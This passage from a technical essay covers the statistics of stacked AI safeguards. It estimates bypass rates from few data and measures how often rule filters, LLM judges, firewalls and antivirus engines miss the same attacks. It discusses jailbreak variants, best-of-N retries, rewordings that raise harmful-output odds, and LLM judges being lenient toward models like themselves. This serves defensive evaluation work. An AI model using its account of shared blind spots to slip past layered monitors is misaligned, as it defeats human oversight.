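| A alone | 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| A and B jointly | 20 of 1,000 | 2% | 1.2% to 3.1% |
| B given A | 20 of 50 | 40% | 26% to 55% |
| B given A, if A were ten times better | 2 of 5 | 40% | 5% to 85% |

With 2 of 5, B could be an excellent backup for A or close to useless.

The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, fails at this sample size. For 2 of 5 it runs from −3% to 83%, and for 0 of 5 it has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that B never misses. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports simulations of small tests in which such intervals contained the true rate much less often than they should. It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which work better with few data. The exact interval is also safe, though often a little wider than necessary.

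### When no attack gets past both layers

Suppose B stops all n of the attacks that got past A. If B's true conditional rate is p and the attacks are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If none of 300 attacks succeeds, for example, we can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1%.

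If B stops every attack that gets past A, the tester needs 29 such attacks to claim with 95% confidence that the conditional rate is below 10%. At a true rate of 10%, the chance that B stops every attack is 5.2% for 28 attacks and 4.7% for 29. The total number of attacks the tester has to try depends on how often A stops them.

| A's bypass rate | Attacks needed, on average, for 29 bypasses of A |
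|---|---|
| 5% | 580 |
| 1% | 2,900 |
| 0.1% | 29,000 |
| 0.01% | 290,000 |

A tester could skip the conditional rate and test the joint rate directly. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 attacks get past both layers takes about 30,000 attacks without a breach. This is almost the same as the 29,000 in the table, because a 0.1% rate for A and a 10% conditional rate for B multiply to 1 in 10,000. Measuring the conditional rate therefore doesn't reduce the number of attacks much, but B has to judge only 29 inputs instead of 30,000, which helps if B is a human reviewer.

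These sample sizes are also optimistic. A tester who wants a 95% chance of collecting 29 bypasses when A misses 0.1% of attacks should plan for about 38,000 attacks. The tester needs 46 bypasses instead of 29 to support the same claim if B misses one of them, and 61 if B misses two. Even if B's true conditional bypass rate is 5%, half the limit, B has only a 23% chance of stopping all 29.

### How far testing can go

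Safety engineers met this problem decades ago, in a more extreme form. Regulators wanted critical systems on civil aircraft to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated what testing could prove about such a requirement. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

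t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After t₀ hours of testing without failure, the chance of another t₀ hours without failure is one half. So a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years, would give only even odds of another billion. Similarly, a stack that has withstood 30,000 attacks has roughly even odds of withstanding all of the next 30,000, assuming attackers keep sending the same kinds.

Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because testing tends to find the frequent faults first. In data from one command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures reached after 40 failures, and 70 times the average reached after 130. A fix can also introduce a new fault. When a developer retrains a stack every day on new jailbreaks, yesterday's clean record is good evidence about today's stack only if the retraining introduced no new weakness.

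Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers couldn't avoid the problem by testing the parts of a redundant system and calculating the reliability of the whole. The calculation requires the dependence between the parts, and measuring that from the system's own behaviour runs into the same problem, just as the 29,000 attacks above are almost as many as the 30,000. Experience with earlier systems isn't enough either. If ten projects in a row have achieved low dependence, and nothing else is known, the estimated chance that the next will do so is 11/12, or 92%, which is far from the near-certainty needed to claim extreme reliability.

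They advise designing the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on an extremely low failure rate. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which an assessor may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A tester can support a claim of that size with about 30,000 realistic demands, but cannot feasibly support a claim of one in a billion.

### Variants of one jailbreak

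All the calculations so far assume that attacks are independent. Red-team attacks rarely are, because someone who finds a working jailbreak will reword it, apply it to other harmful requests and send it again.

Suppose the 50 attacks that got past A are ten variants each of five jailbreaks, and B treats all variants of a jailbreak alike. B's 20 misses then come from two jailbreaks, so the effective count is 2 of 5, and the interval is 5% to 85% instead of 26% to 55%. Likewise, if B stops 29 variants of one jailbreak, they may count as only one observation.

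Usually the variants are similar without being identical in effect. Survey statisticians describe this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

1 + ρ × (m − 1)

where m is the average number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would carry the same information. With ten variants per jailbreak and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 50 bypasses are worth about nine.

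*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that correcting for groups of related questions in ordinary evaluations made the standard error up to three times as large. A threefold increase is equivalent to having one ninth as many questions.

The tester can calculate an interval by resampling whole attack families. They sort A's bypasses into families by the underlying trick, then draw families at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many families as the original data. A family might appear twice in the sample or not at all, and each appearance includes all its attacks. The tester divides the number of joint bypasses in the sample by the number of A's bypasses in it, repeats the whole process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, does this for grouped questions and for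 repeated answers to the same question.

Resampling can't add information to the test. If B stopped everything, every resample also gives a conditional rate of zero, so the tester has to apply the rule of three to the number of families. Clustered standard errors, a related method, come out too small when there are too few groups, and *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50. Few red-team exercises produce 50 unrelated ways past a strong layer. With five families, I would trust the exact interval for 2 of 5 more than any resampled one.

 

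Sorting attacks into families takes judgement. Two prompts might have similar outcomes because they share a disguise or because they ask for the same thing. A cautious tester can try both groupings and report the wider interval. Grouping matters because the jailbreaks in a test are a sample of those that attackers might use. If the test covered all of them, the choice of jailbreaks would add no uncertainty.

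### Why phi breaks down for strong layers

Phi, the correlation between two layers' misses, becomes useless as either layer's miss rate approaches zero. If layer A misses nothing, phi, the dependence ratio and the conditional bypass rate are all undefined.

A single miss makes them defined but not informative. Suppose A misses one attack in 1,000 and B misses 40.

| | B also misses A's one bypass | B stops A's one bypass |
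|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.155 | −0.006 |
| Conditional bypass rate of B given A | 100% | 0% |
| Dependence ratio | 25 | 0 |

No other values are possible, so the result of one attack determines whether the layers seem to overlap completely or not at all. Even complete overlap gives a phi of only 0.155, which a reader could easily mistake for near-independence.

A common fix for tables with empty cells is to add 0.5 to each cell before calculating the odds ratio. If A misses no attacks and B misses 40, this gives an odds ratio of about 24, which looks like strong dependence but comes entirely from the added halves.

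The method therefore gives the least information about the strongest safeguards. A classifier that misses one attack in 10,000 yields almost no bypasses for measuring overlap, compared with plenty from a weak filter that misses half. Yang also had too few misses to confirm that text-matching rules and language-model judges fail independently. Researchers can get more from a small number of bypasses in several ways, each of which replaces missing data with an assumption.

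### Sampling in stages

Splitting the joint rate into conditional factors reduces the number of attacks needed only if the tester can generate new attacks that already pass the earlier layers. Suppose each of three layers lets through 1% of the attacks that reach it, so one attack in a million gets past all three. A tester who starts from scratch each time needs about 100 million attacks to see 100 breaches. If the tester can generate attacks that already pass the earlier layers, about 10,000 per layer, or 30,000 in all, are enough to see 100 passes at each layer.

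A technique called multilevel splitting tries to provide those fresh attacks. The tester copies the attacks that pass A, alters the copies and discards any that A now stops. The share of the remaining copies that also pass B estimates B's conditional bypass rate, and those that pass B become the starting point for C. This assumes that the altered copies are a representative sample of all attacks that can pass A. If the alterations are too small, the tester ends up with thousands of variants of a few jailbreaks.

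Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested a version of this inside single models. They estimated how often small language models, with one to four neural-network layers, would choose a particular next token on random inputs. Each stage required the token to come closer to being the model's first choice. They used 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and took the true values from about four billion samples.

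Older methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another, which recombined parts of the models' internal activations as if they were independent, tended to overestimate. Splitting came closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. The ranking of the methods depended on the penalty for underestimates. When Parulekar and Liu made that penalty severe, the method that tended to overestimate scored best. A safeguard developer might reasonably prefer it too, since underestimating a bypass rate is usually the more dangerous mistake.

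Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a similar idea while a model is writing its answer. They start many answers with equal weights and pause at intervals. At each pause, they use signals from inside the model to copy the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards harm and drop some of the others. They then adjust the weights so that each group of similar answers keeps the same total weight. The sum of the harmful answers' final weights estimates the probability of a harmful answer. Poor signals make this estimate vary more from run to run, but it remains unbiased.

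Multiplying separate estimates also compounds their uncertainty. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) note this problem for AI agents whose plans must pass three kinds of safety check. The interval around the combined estimate widens with each layer, as the worked example shows.

| Layers | Direct 95% interval for the joint rate | Range from multiplying the limits for each stage |
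|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.2% to 3.1% | 1.0% to 3.6% |
| A, B and C | 0.16% to 1.2% | 0.09% to 1.8% |

When all the counts come from one test, splitting the estimate into stages only makes it less precise. Splitting helps when the tester puts the extra effort into the later stages, where the samples are smallest.

When failures are positively correlated, assuming that layers fail independently is optimistic for a safeguard stack, because a breach requires every layer to fail. Bensalem and colleagues describe the same assumption as pessimistic, which is true of their design because it is unsafe if any one of its layers fails.

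### Replaying collected bypasses

A developer may already have attacks that bypassed layer A, from earlier red-teaming, bounty programmes or user reports. If layer A misses 0.1% of attacks, replaying 200 of these known bypasses on layer B takes much less work than launching the roughly 200,000 new attacks needed to obtain 200 new ones.

The estimated conditional rate depends on how the attacks were collected. If people submitted only attacks that beat the whole stack, the estimate is 100%, because every attack in the collection got past B. If the attacks come from B's log of blocked requests, the estimate is 0%. Using attacks that people designed against A alone avoids both errors, but probably gives too low a rate for an attacker who is trying to beat both layers.

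The mix of attacks in the collection also affects the estimate. Suppose 80% of the attacks that get past A in use are role-play prompts, of which B misses 10%, and 20% are coded messages, of which B misses 70%. The true conditional rate is 22%. If the collection contains equal numbers of each, replaying it against B gives 40%. The tester can recover the 22% by weighting each type by its share in use, but only if the shares are known and the collection includes every type.

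### Loosening a layer and extrapolating

If layer A blocks anything that scores above a threshold, a tester can raise the threshold to settings where A misses 20%, 10% and 5% of attacks. The tester can then measure layer B's conditional bypass rate at each setting and extrapolate the trend to the threshold in use.

Using a figure from a loosened setting without extending the trend would usually underestimate B's conditional bypass rate. In the earlier example of shared difficulty, where B missed half of the hard inputs and almost none of the easy ones, that rate was 43%. If the tester loosens A until it misses 20% of the easy inputs and 80% of the hard ones, the rate falls to 16%, because most of the extra inputs A lets through are easy for B. As A becomes stricter, the rate climbs towards 50% and levels off. A straight line through a few loose settings could miss where it levels off.

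The best evidence that extrapolation can work comes from a related problem. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studied models that developers had fine-tuned to make a particular failure rarer. One was a Qwen model with extra training to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Neither the original nor the fine-tuned model would typically fail in 2,000 attempts. By the rule of three, each failure rate was then probably below 0.15%, but that bound couldn't show whether the training had helped.

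Their method compares the two models' probabilities for each next token and reverses the change that the fine-tuning made. It then pushes further in the same direction, past the original model, until failures are common. In the Qwen example, 1,024 attempts at one such setting produced 124 failures. Over a certain range, the logarithm of the failure rate falls in roughly a straight line as the setting moves back towards the fine-tuned model:

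estimated rate = measured rate × exp(−slope × distance)

The slope comes from the same 124 failures, since the models' token probabilities show how much less likely each failure becomes as the setting moves back. The line bends where failures are so common that the rate can't rise much further, so the measurement has to be taken below that region. Reichherzer and colleagues find a suitable setting without labelling any outputs, by tracking how far the altered model's outputs have drifted from the original's.

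Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. That is good accuracy for about 1,000 labelled attempts, but it applies to one model's failures. A safeguard threshold is a different kind of parameter, and refusal training and rule filters have no threshold to loosen.

### Stating a prior

A Bayesian estimate combines the data with a prior, an explicit statement of what the tester believed about the rate beforehand. It can be computed even when no attack has passed both layers. Suppose layer B has stopped every attack that got past layer A, and three testers began with different beliefs about how much the layers overlap.

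| Belief before the test | Estimated conditional rate after 0 of 5 | After 0 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely | 14% | 1.9% |
| Strong overlap, as if B had missed 5 of 10 earlier bypasses | 33% | 8.3% |
| Little overlap, as if B had missed 1 of 20 earlier bypasses | 4% | 1.4% |

After five bypasses, the estimates differ by a factor of eight, almost entirely because they use different priors. After 50, they differ by a factor of six, though all three are now below 10%.

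The software literature supports only a vague prior. Littlewood and colleagues found clear evidence that building several different versions of a program brings some gain in reliability over a single version, but they found little agreement beyond that. Measurements on similar layers are a better basis for a prior. Yang's two language-model judges had a conditional bypass rate of 49%, which would justify the second prior for another pair of judges, but not for a rule filter and an activation probe.

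Littlewood and Strigini preferred Bayesian methods because they make clear where confidence in an estimate comes from. They also pointed out that anyone who concludes from a short test that the failure rate is very low must have believed it almost as strongly before the test. A developer who reports a Bayesian estimate should therefore publish the prior and show how the estimate changes under a more pessimistic prior.

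### Comparing two red teams

Capture–recapture can also estimate how many jailbreaks nobody has found yet. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes the method for software flaws: one team reviews the code and leaves the flaws it finds in place, and a second team then searches for flaws independently. If many of the second team's finds are already on the first team's list, few flaws probably remain. The estimated total, known as the Lincoln index, is

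(first team's finds × second team's finds) / finds in common

Suppose one red team finds 40 distinct jailbreaks that get past A, another finds 30, and 21 of these were found by both. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 21, or about 57. The teams have found 49 between them, so about eight should remain undiscovered.

Now suppose that 20 of the jailbreaks are well known and both teams find them all. Another 200 are obscure, and the first team finds 20 of these and the second finds 10, with one in common. The counts are the same as in the last paragraph, but 171 jailbreaks actually remain unfound. The method undercounts because both teams find the same easy cases, which makes their searches look more complete than they are. Teams with different specialities can make it overcount, since they would have few finds in common even if few jailbreaks remained.

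A tester could estimate how many jailbreaks pass A and how many pass both layers, then divide the second number by the first. But the result is the share of jailbreaks passing A that also pass B, and it counts a popular jailbreak the same as one that nobody uses. *Vulnerability Forecasting* also notes that the index describes a codebase that doesn't change. A stack that changes between the two teams' searches doesn't meet that condition.

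### Methods for rare model behaviour

Research on rare model behaviour offers more developed tools. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two estimation methods on small language models. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for that search. The other method extrapolates from the models' internal activity. Importance sampling did better, and both beat ordinary random sampling.

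A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on the thousandth try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each prompt an elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if every attack in the test has failed, these probabilities distinguish prompts that might succeed if repeated from those with almost no chance.

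The forecast uses the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Jones and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the best of 100 prompts works 0.01% of the time and the best of 1,000 works 0.1% of the time, the forecast is about 0.6% for the best of 10,000 and 2% for the best of 100,000.

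They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast behavior across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, from 100 to 1,000 prompts, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of extrapolating from the extreme ones.

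Attackers can also retry a single request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a beta distribution to the success rates of different requests after a few attempts at each, then predicts how many requests will succeed after many attempts. The result depends on how much success rates vary between requests. If every request has a 1% chance per attempt, about 63% will succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If the chances average 1% but many are well below that and a few well above, the share could be about 50%.

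Importance sampling has improved since Wu and Hilton's work. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version of it, collect harmful answers from that version, and give each answer a weight:

weight = probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version

An answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely to give than the original model counts as one thousandth of a failure. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the unsafe version by adjusting the model's weights, which lets them estimate the probability of much rarer events. They tested only models with up to 2.6 billion parameters.

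| Source | Rarest events or largest jump tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | From 900 prompts to 90,000 | Within a factor of 10 in 86% of misuse forecasts |
| Angell and colleagues | About 1 in 10,000 | Matches direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | About 1 in 100,000 | Within a factor of 3 for 37 of 41 estimates |
| Yang and colleagues | About 1 in a billion | For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of repeated estimates typically within a factor of about 16 |

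These tests covered single models, not stacks, but importance sampling could be extended to one important pair of layers, refusal training and an output classifier. A tester could collect harmful answers from the unsafe version and run each through the classifier. The total importance weight of the answers the classifier misses, divided by that of all the harmful answers, would estimate the classifier's bypass rate given that refusal training has failed. This requires access to the model's weights, which developers have and most outside testers don't.

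An estimate for one prompt may be far off for another, even when both ask the same question. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful questions without trying to disguise them. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model rose from about one in a million to 19%. An attacker can find such cases deliberately by trying many wordings. Jones and colleagues assume that the prompts in use resemble those in the test and that attackers don't adapt. They leave open how accurate their forecasts would be otherwise.

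## Do layers of different kinds miss different inputs?

The case for multiplying bypass rates depends on layers built on different principles tending to miss different inputs. Researchers have tested this with fixed sets of inputs, first on firewalls and antivirus software and more recently on safeguards for AI agents. None of these tests included an adaptive attacker, so they measure only how much the layers' misses overlap before anyone looks for inputs that get past every layer.

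### Firewalls and antivirus software

Companies have stacked security products for decades. Firewalls and intrusion prevention systems inspect network traffic, while endpoint products (antivirus software) run on each computer. *Correlation Of Detection Failures* (Frei, 2013) used test results from the company NSS Labs to measure how often 37 of these products missed the same attacks. The attacks were exploits, code or data that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, and the largest test used 1,711 of them. No single product stopped every exploit in its test, and only 19 of 606 pairs of products (3%) did.

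Pairing products still lowered the average failure rate, from 5.8% to 0.8% for network devices and from 45.4% to 26.0% for endpoint products. The endpoint figures are rough because that test used only 43 exploits.

Multiplying the two layers' bypass rates as if they were independent usually predicts too large an improvement. The product was too low for 554 of the 606 pairs (91%), by an average factor of 6.1. It was more than ten times too low for 58 pairs and 87 times too low for the worst one.

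| Products paired | Average single failure rate | Predicted joint rate | Measured joint rate | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint products, 2012 | 45.4% | 20.5% | 26.0% | 1.3 |
| Intrusion prevention systems, 2012 | 5.6% | 0.29% | 0.77% | 2.6 |
| Firewalls, 2012 | 8.9% | 0.74% | 1.06% | 1.4 |
| Firewalls, 2013 | 4.0% | 0.15% | 0.87% | 5.8 |
| Intrusion prevention with 2012 firewalls | 5.6% and 8.9% | 0.50% | 1.07% | 2.2 |
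| Intrusion prevention with 2013 firewalls | 5.5% and 3.0% | 0.16% | 0.46% | 2.8 |

The endpoint products seem closest to independence, with a ratio of 1.3, but each product misses nearly half the exploits, so the ratio could hardly have gone above 2.2. The 2013 firewalls have a ratio of 5.8, yet the average rates correspond to a phi of roughly 0.2 for both the firewalls and the endpoint products.

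Eight exploits got past all nine of the 2013 firewalls. They made up 0.47% of the exploits tested, more than half of the average joint rate of 0.87%. No combination of those firewalls would have stopped them, so the joint rate could not fall below 0.47%. The common-shock model describes this kind of floor.

Mixing two kinds of network device did not remove the overlap. Intrusion prevention systems paired with the 2012 firewalls had a ratio of 2.2, which falls between the ratios for pairs of intrusion prevention systems and pairs of 2012 firewalls. Frei attributes the overlap to most vendors relying on the same threat intelligence and vulnerability research, which leaves their products with the same gaps. The study doesn't test this, but it is plausible, because two products can inspect traffic in different ways and still fail to recognise an exploit that neither vendor has heard of. An endpoint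 product and a network device probably differ more, but Frei left those pairs out because the two tests had too few exploits in common.

Layers of the same kind can also catch inputs that the others miss. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) tested only the part of antivirus software that compares files with signatures, or stored patterns from known malware. The researchers collected 1,599 malware samples from decoy computers in 2008 and submitted each one to 32 antivirus engines every day for up to 30 days. They dropped the six engines that missed more than 10%, because including them would have exaggerated the benefit of combining products.

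None of the remaining 26 engines detected everything on its own, but 80 of the 325 pairs (25%) did, as did 52% of groups of three and every group of fifteen. All these engines used signatures, so combining them probably helped because vendors had different signatures rather than different mechanisms.

Two engines that together detect everything may still not fail independently, because strong engines miss so little that chance alone would often leave them with no misses in common. The published counts do show dependence among weaker pairs. Ten engines each missed between 1% and 10% of submissions, and the other sixteen each missed less than 1%. If engines failed independently, a pair could miss 0.1% or more of submissions only if both engines were among those ten. That allows at most 45 such pairs, but there were 131.

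The samples were also less varied than you would expect from their number. Some malware rewrites itself each time it spreads, so Bishop and colleagues may have counted one program many times, just as a red team might count ten versions of one jailbreak as ten jailbreaks.

In *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (2013), Cukier, Gashi and colleagues found similar benefits from combining engines on newer malware, using 922 samples from August 2012. They also noticed that some engines stopped detecting malware they had caught earlier, including one that did so with 139 samples. An update to one layer can therefore change its overlap with another even if the attacks stay the same.

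### Rules and judges for agent actions

Yang compared five safeguard layers for AI agents on 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One layer was a set of 174 text-matching rules. The other four were language-model judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

The table covers the 560 harmful actions. It counts a referral to a human as a miss.

| Pair | Both missed | Expected if independent | Equivalent independent layers |
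|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 10 | 7.7 | 1.88 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 10.6 | 1.86 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 8.5 | 2.09 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 14 | 14.9 | 2.03 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 31 | 7.5 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 27 | 6.0 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 10.5 | 1.44 |
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 8.3 | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 52 | 14.5 | 1.30 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 11.7 | 1.22 |

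The four pairs that include the rules have 45 joint misses in total, against about 42 expected under independence. The six pairs of judges have 230 joint misses, against about 58 expected. Two judges are equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while the rules and a judge are equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1.

The earlier figures for two judges (Haiku and Opus) and for the rules with Opus show a similar split. Those figures count referrals as stops.

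The error from multiplying miss rates grows with the number of judges. When referrals are again counted as misses, all four judges missed the same 19 actions, whereas multiplying their miss rates predicts about 0.2 such actions.

Yang also measured what a further layer would add to a stack of three judges. The four possible trios from the four judges let through a total of 98 actions, counting an action once for each trio it got past. The remaining judge would have blocked 22 of the 98, and the rules would have blocked 86. The conditional bypass rate after three judges have failed is thus 78% for a fourth judge and 12% for the rules. Tested alone, the judges miss 13% of the actions on average and the rules miss 14%.

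Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Pairs that included GPT-5.5 were worth 1.34 to 1.44 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude judges. Even this small advantage is doubtful, because GPT-5.5's verdicts came from an older run with no record of the exact model version or settings. Yang therefore tested a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, on 431 of the harmful actions and recorded the model version for every call. Its pairs with the other judges were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, while its pair with the rules was worth 1.83.

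The amount of overlap was also more stable than the single-layer rates. Yang reran the Claude judges with fixed model versions, including an older Sonnet that missed far fewer actions. The pairs of judges were worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the pairs with the rules were worth 1.88 to 2.18. Both ranges were close to the earlier figures.

Yang's results are good evidence that the misses of general-purpose chat models overlap with one another much more than with those of a list of text patterns. But a chat model and a list of patterns are about as different as two safeguards can be. Yang did not test activation probes or classifiers trained for one purpose, which may fall somewhere in between.

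### How independent are the rules?

The rules and the judges had no detectable overlap, but Yang's test for independence was inconclusive. It required the 90% interval for each pair's odds ratio to lie between 0.5 and 2, and none of the four pairs that include the rules passed. The rules and GPT-5.5 had only two joint misses when referrals counted as stops, so their interval ran from 0.31 to 10. Three of the four pairs had too few joint misses to pass even if their odds ratio had been exactly 1.

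A looser standard, which required phi to be between −0.3 and 0.3, was useless. All four pairs that included the rules met it, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose odds ratio was above 8. Yang had decided in advance to discard any standard that a clearly dependent pair of judges could pass.

Within the three collections of actions, all four odds ratios for the rules were above 1 (1.7 to 4.0), which suggests some overlap. This evidence is weak because none of the ratios differed significantly from 1 and all four depend on the same rule misses. I still expect the true overlap to be above zero.

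The developers of the rules had already worked with most of the test data. They had tuned the rules on one collection and used another to find missing rules, and these two collections supplied 473 of the 560 harmful actions. The other 87 came from the unfamiliar areas, where the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions. Even if two layers fail independently, a layer that misses half of all attacks will miss half of the attacks that get past the other.

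On the largest collection, the rules and a judge together missed significantly fewer actions than two judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons. On the 87 unfamiliar actions, they did better than two judges in only one of the 12. A developer choosing a second layer therefore needs to know how well it covers the relevant attacks as well as how differently it works from the first.

The unfamiliar actions were also relatively clear-cut, because the project dropped the 31 of 224 candidates that a language model and a human annotator labelled differently. The annotator labelled every candidate without seeing the model's labels. The overlap between rules and judges might be larger or smaller on cases that people find hard to classify.

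### A harder set of commands

All three collections came from the project that built the rules, so Yang also ran the rules and the three Claude judges on RedCode-Exec, a collection of risky code from another research team. Of 558 command-line snippets, the rules missed 431 and each judge missed between 336 and 407.

Yang compared these results with the main test on a scale where 0 means the misses overlap as much as possible and 1 means they are independent.

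| Pairs | Main test | RedCode-Exec |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 0.86 to 1.10 | 0.43 to 0.49 |
| Two judges | 0.08 to 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

The rules' misses still overlapped less with the judges' misses than the judges' misses did with one another, but the rules had lost about half of their apparent independence. With referrals counted as stops, shared difficulty accounted for 76% to 91% of the extra joint misses between the rules and the judges, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

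### Better alone, no better in the stack

A layer can improve on its own without improving the stack. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud systems, which lowered the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. Of the 98 actions that had got past three judges, the larger set of rules blocked the same 86 as before. The pack newly blocked 15 of the 87 unfamiliar actions, but all four judges had already blocked those.

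The pack also increased the measured overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses on the unfamiliar actions. It removed only rule misses that the judges caught, so joint misses stayed the same while the rules' total misses fell. This raised the judges' conditional bypass rate given a rule miss, although the judges had not changed and the stack was no worse.

By contrast, a crude list of 50 banned patterns, which missed 86% of the harmful actions on its own, blocked 9 of the 98. A layer's miss rate on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much it will add to a stack. But the least accurate layer isn't necessarily the best one to add, since the full set of rules blocked far more of the 98 than the crude list did.

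### How scoring changed the conclusions

Yang found that five conclusions depend on how referrals are scored. All five involve GPT-5.5, which referred far more actions to a human than any other layer did.

| Result | Referrals count as stops | Referrals count as misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's single-layer miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Phi between GPT-5.5 and each other judge | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
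| Actions that GPT-5.5 blocks after the three Claude judges miss them | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for pairs with GPT-5.5 | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which the rules and a judge significantly outperform two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

GPT-5.5 appears to be the most accurate judge and the one that overlaps least with the others, but only if referrals count as stops. If they count as misses, its accuracy and overlap are both typical.

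The scoring of referrals can also change which stack looks safer. The four judges together miss five actions if referrals count as stops and 19 if they count as misses, while the rules with Opus miss seven either way. A developer with enough reviewers to check every referral before the action goes ahead could reasonably choose the four judges. In an unattended system, the rules with one judge would be the better choice on these data, and probably much cheaper.

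### Language models make similar mistakes

The overlap between judges from different companies fits broader research on language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. In another set of 349 models, tested on questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

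Models from the same company agreed more often than others. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies. Models from different companies can also agree closely. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

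Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models gave the same wrong answer, counting only questions that both got wrong, so it is not a conditional bypass rate. A safeguard that must either block or allow a harmful input can be wrong in only one way, so two safeguards that both miss it always agree. The 60% is more useful as a clue to why models make the same mistakes. If they had guessed at hard questions, their wrong answers would match less often, although some wrong options are probably tempting to anyone.

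Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also covers whether models fail on the same questions. For yes-or-no decisions without confidence scores, it reduces to

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where two models agree if both are right or both are wrong, and the expected agreement assumes that they err independently. In the worked example, layers A and B agree on 950 of 1,000 inputs, and independence predicts agreement on 914. The measure is therefore (0.95 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914) = 0.42, almost the same as phi. The full version also takes account of which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

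Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Replacing two judges with more capable ones might therefore reduce each judge's misses but make the remaining misses overlap more. The models in the study were released by early 2025, though the newer judges in Yang's test also overlapped strongly.

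Models can also be too lenient when judging similar models. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after accounting for the accuracy of the models being marked. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own company. An output classifier built on the same model family as the target model might be similarly lenient, but neither study tested judges on harmful requests.

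Different training methods don't guarantee different failures. Goel and colleagues cite research on unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Its developers proposed it as a complement to refusal training, but later research found that the two have similar effects on the model.

### Nine judges on one task

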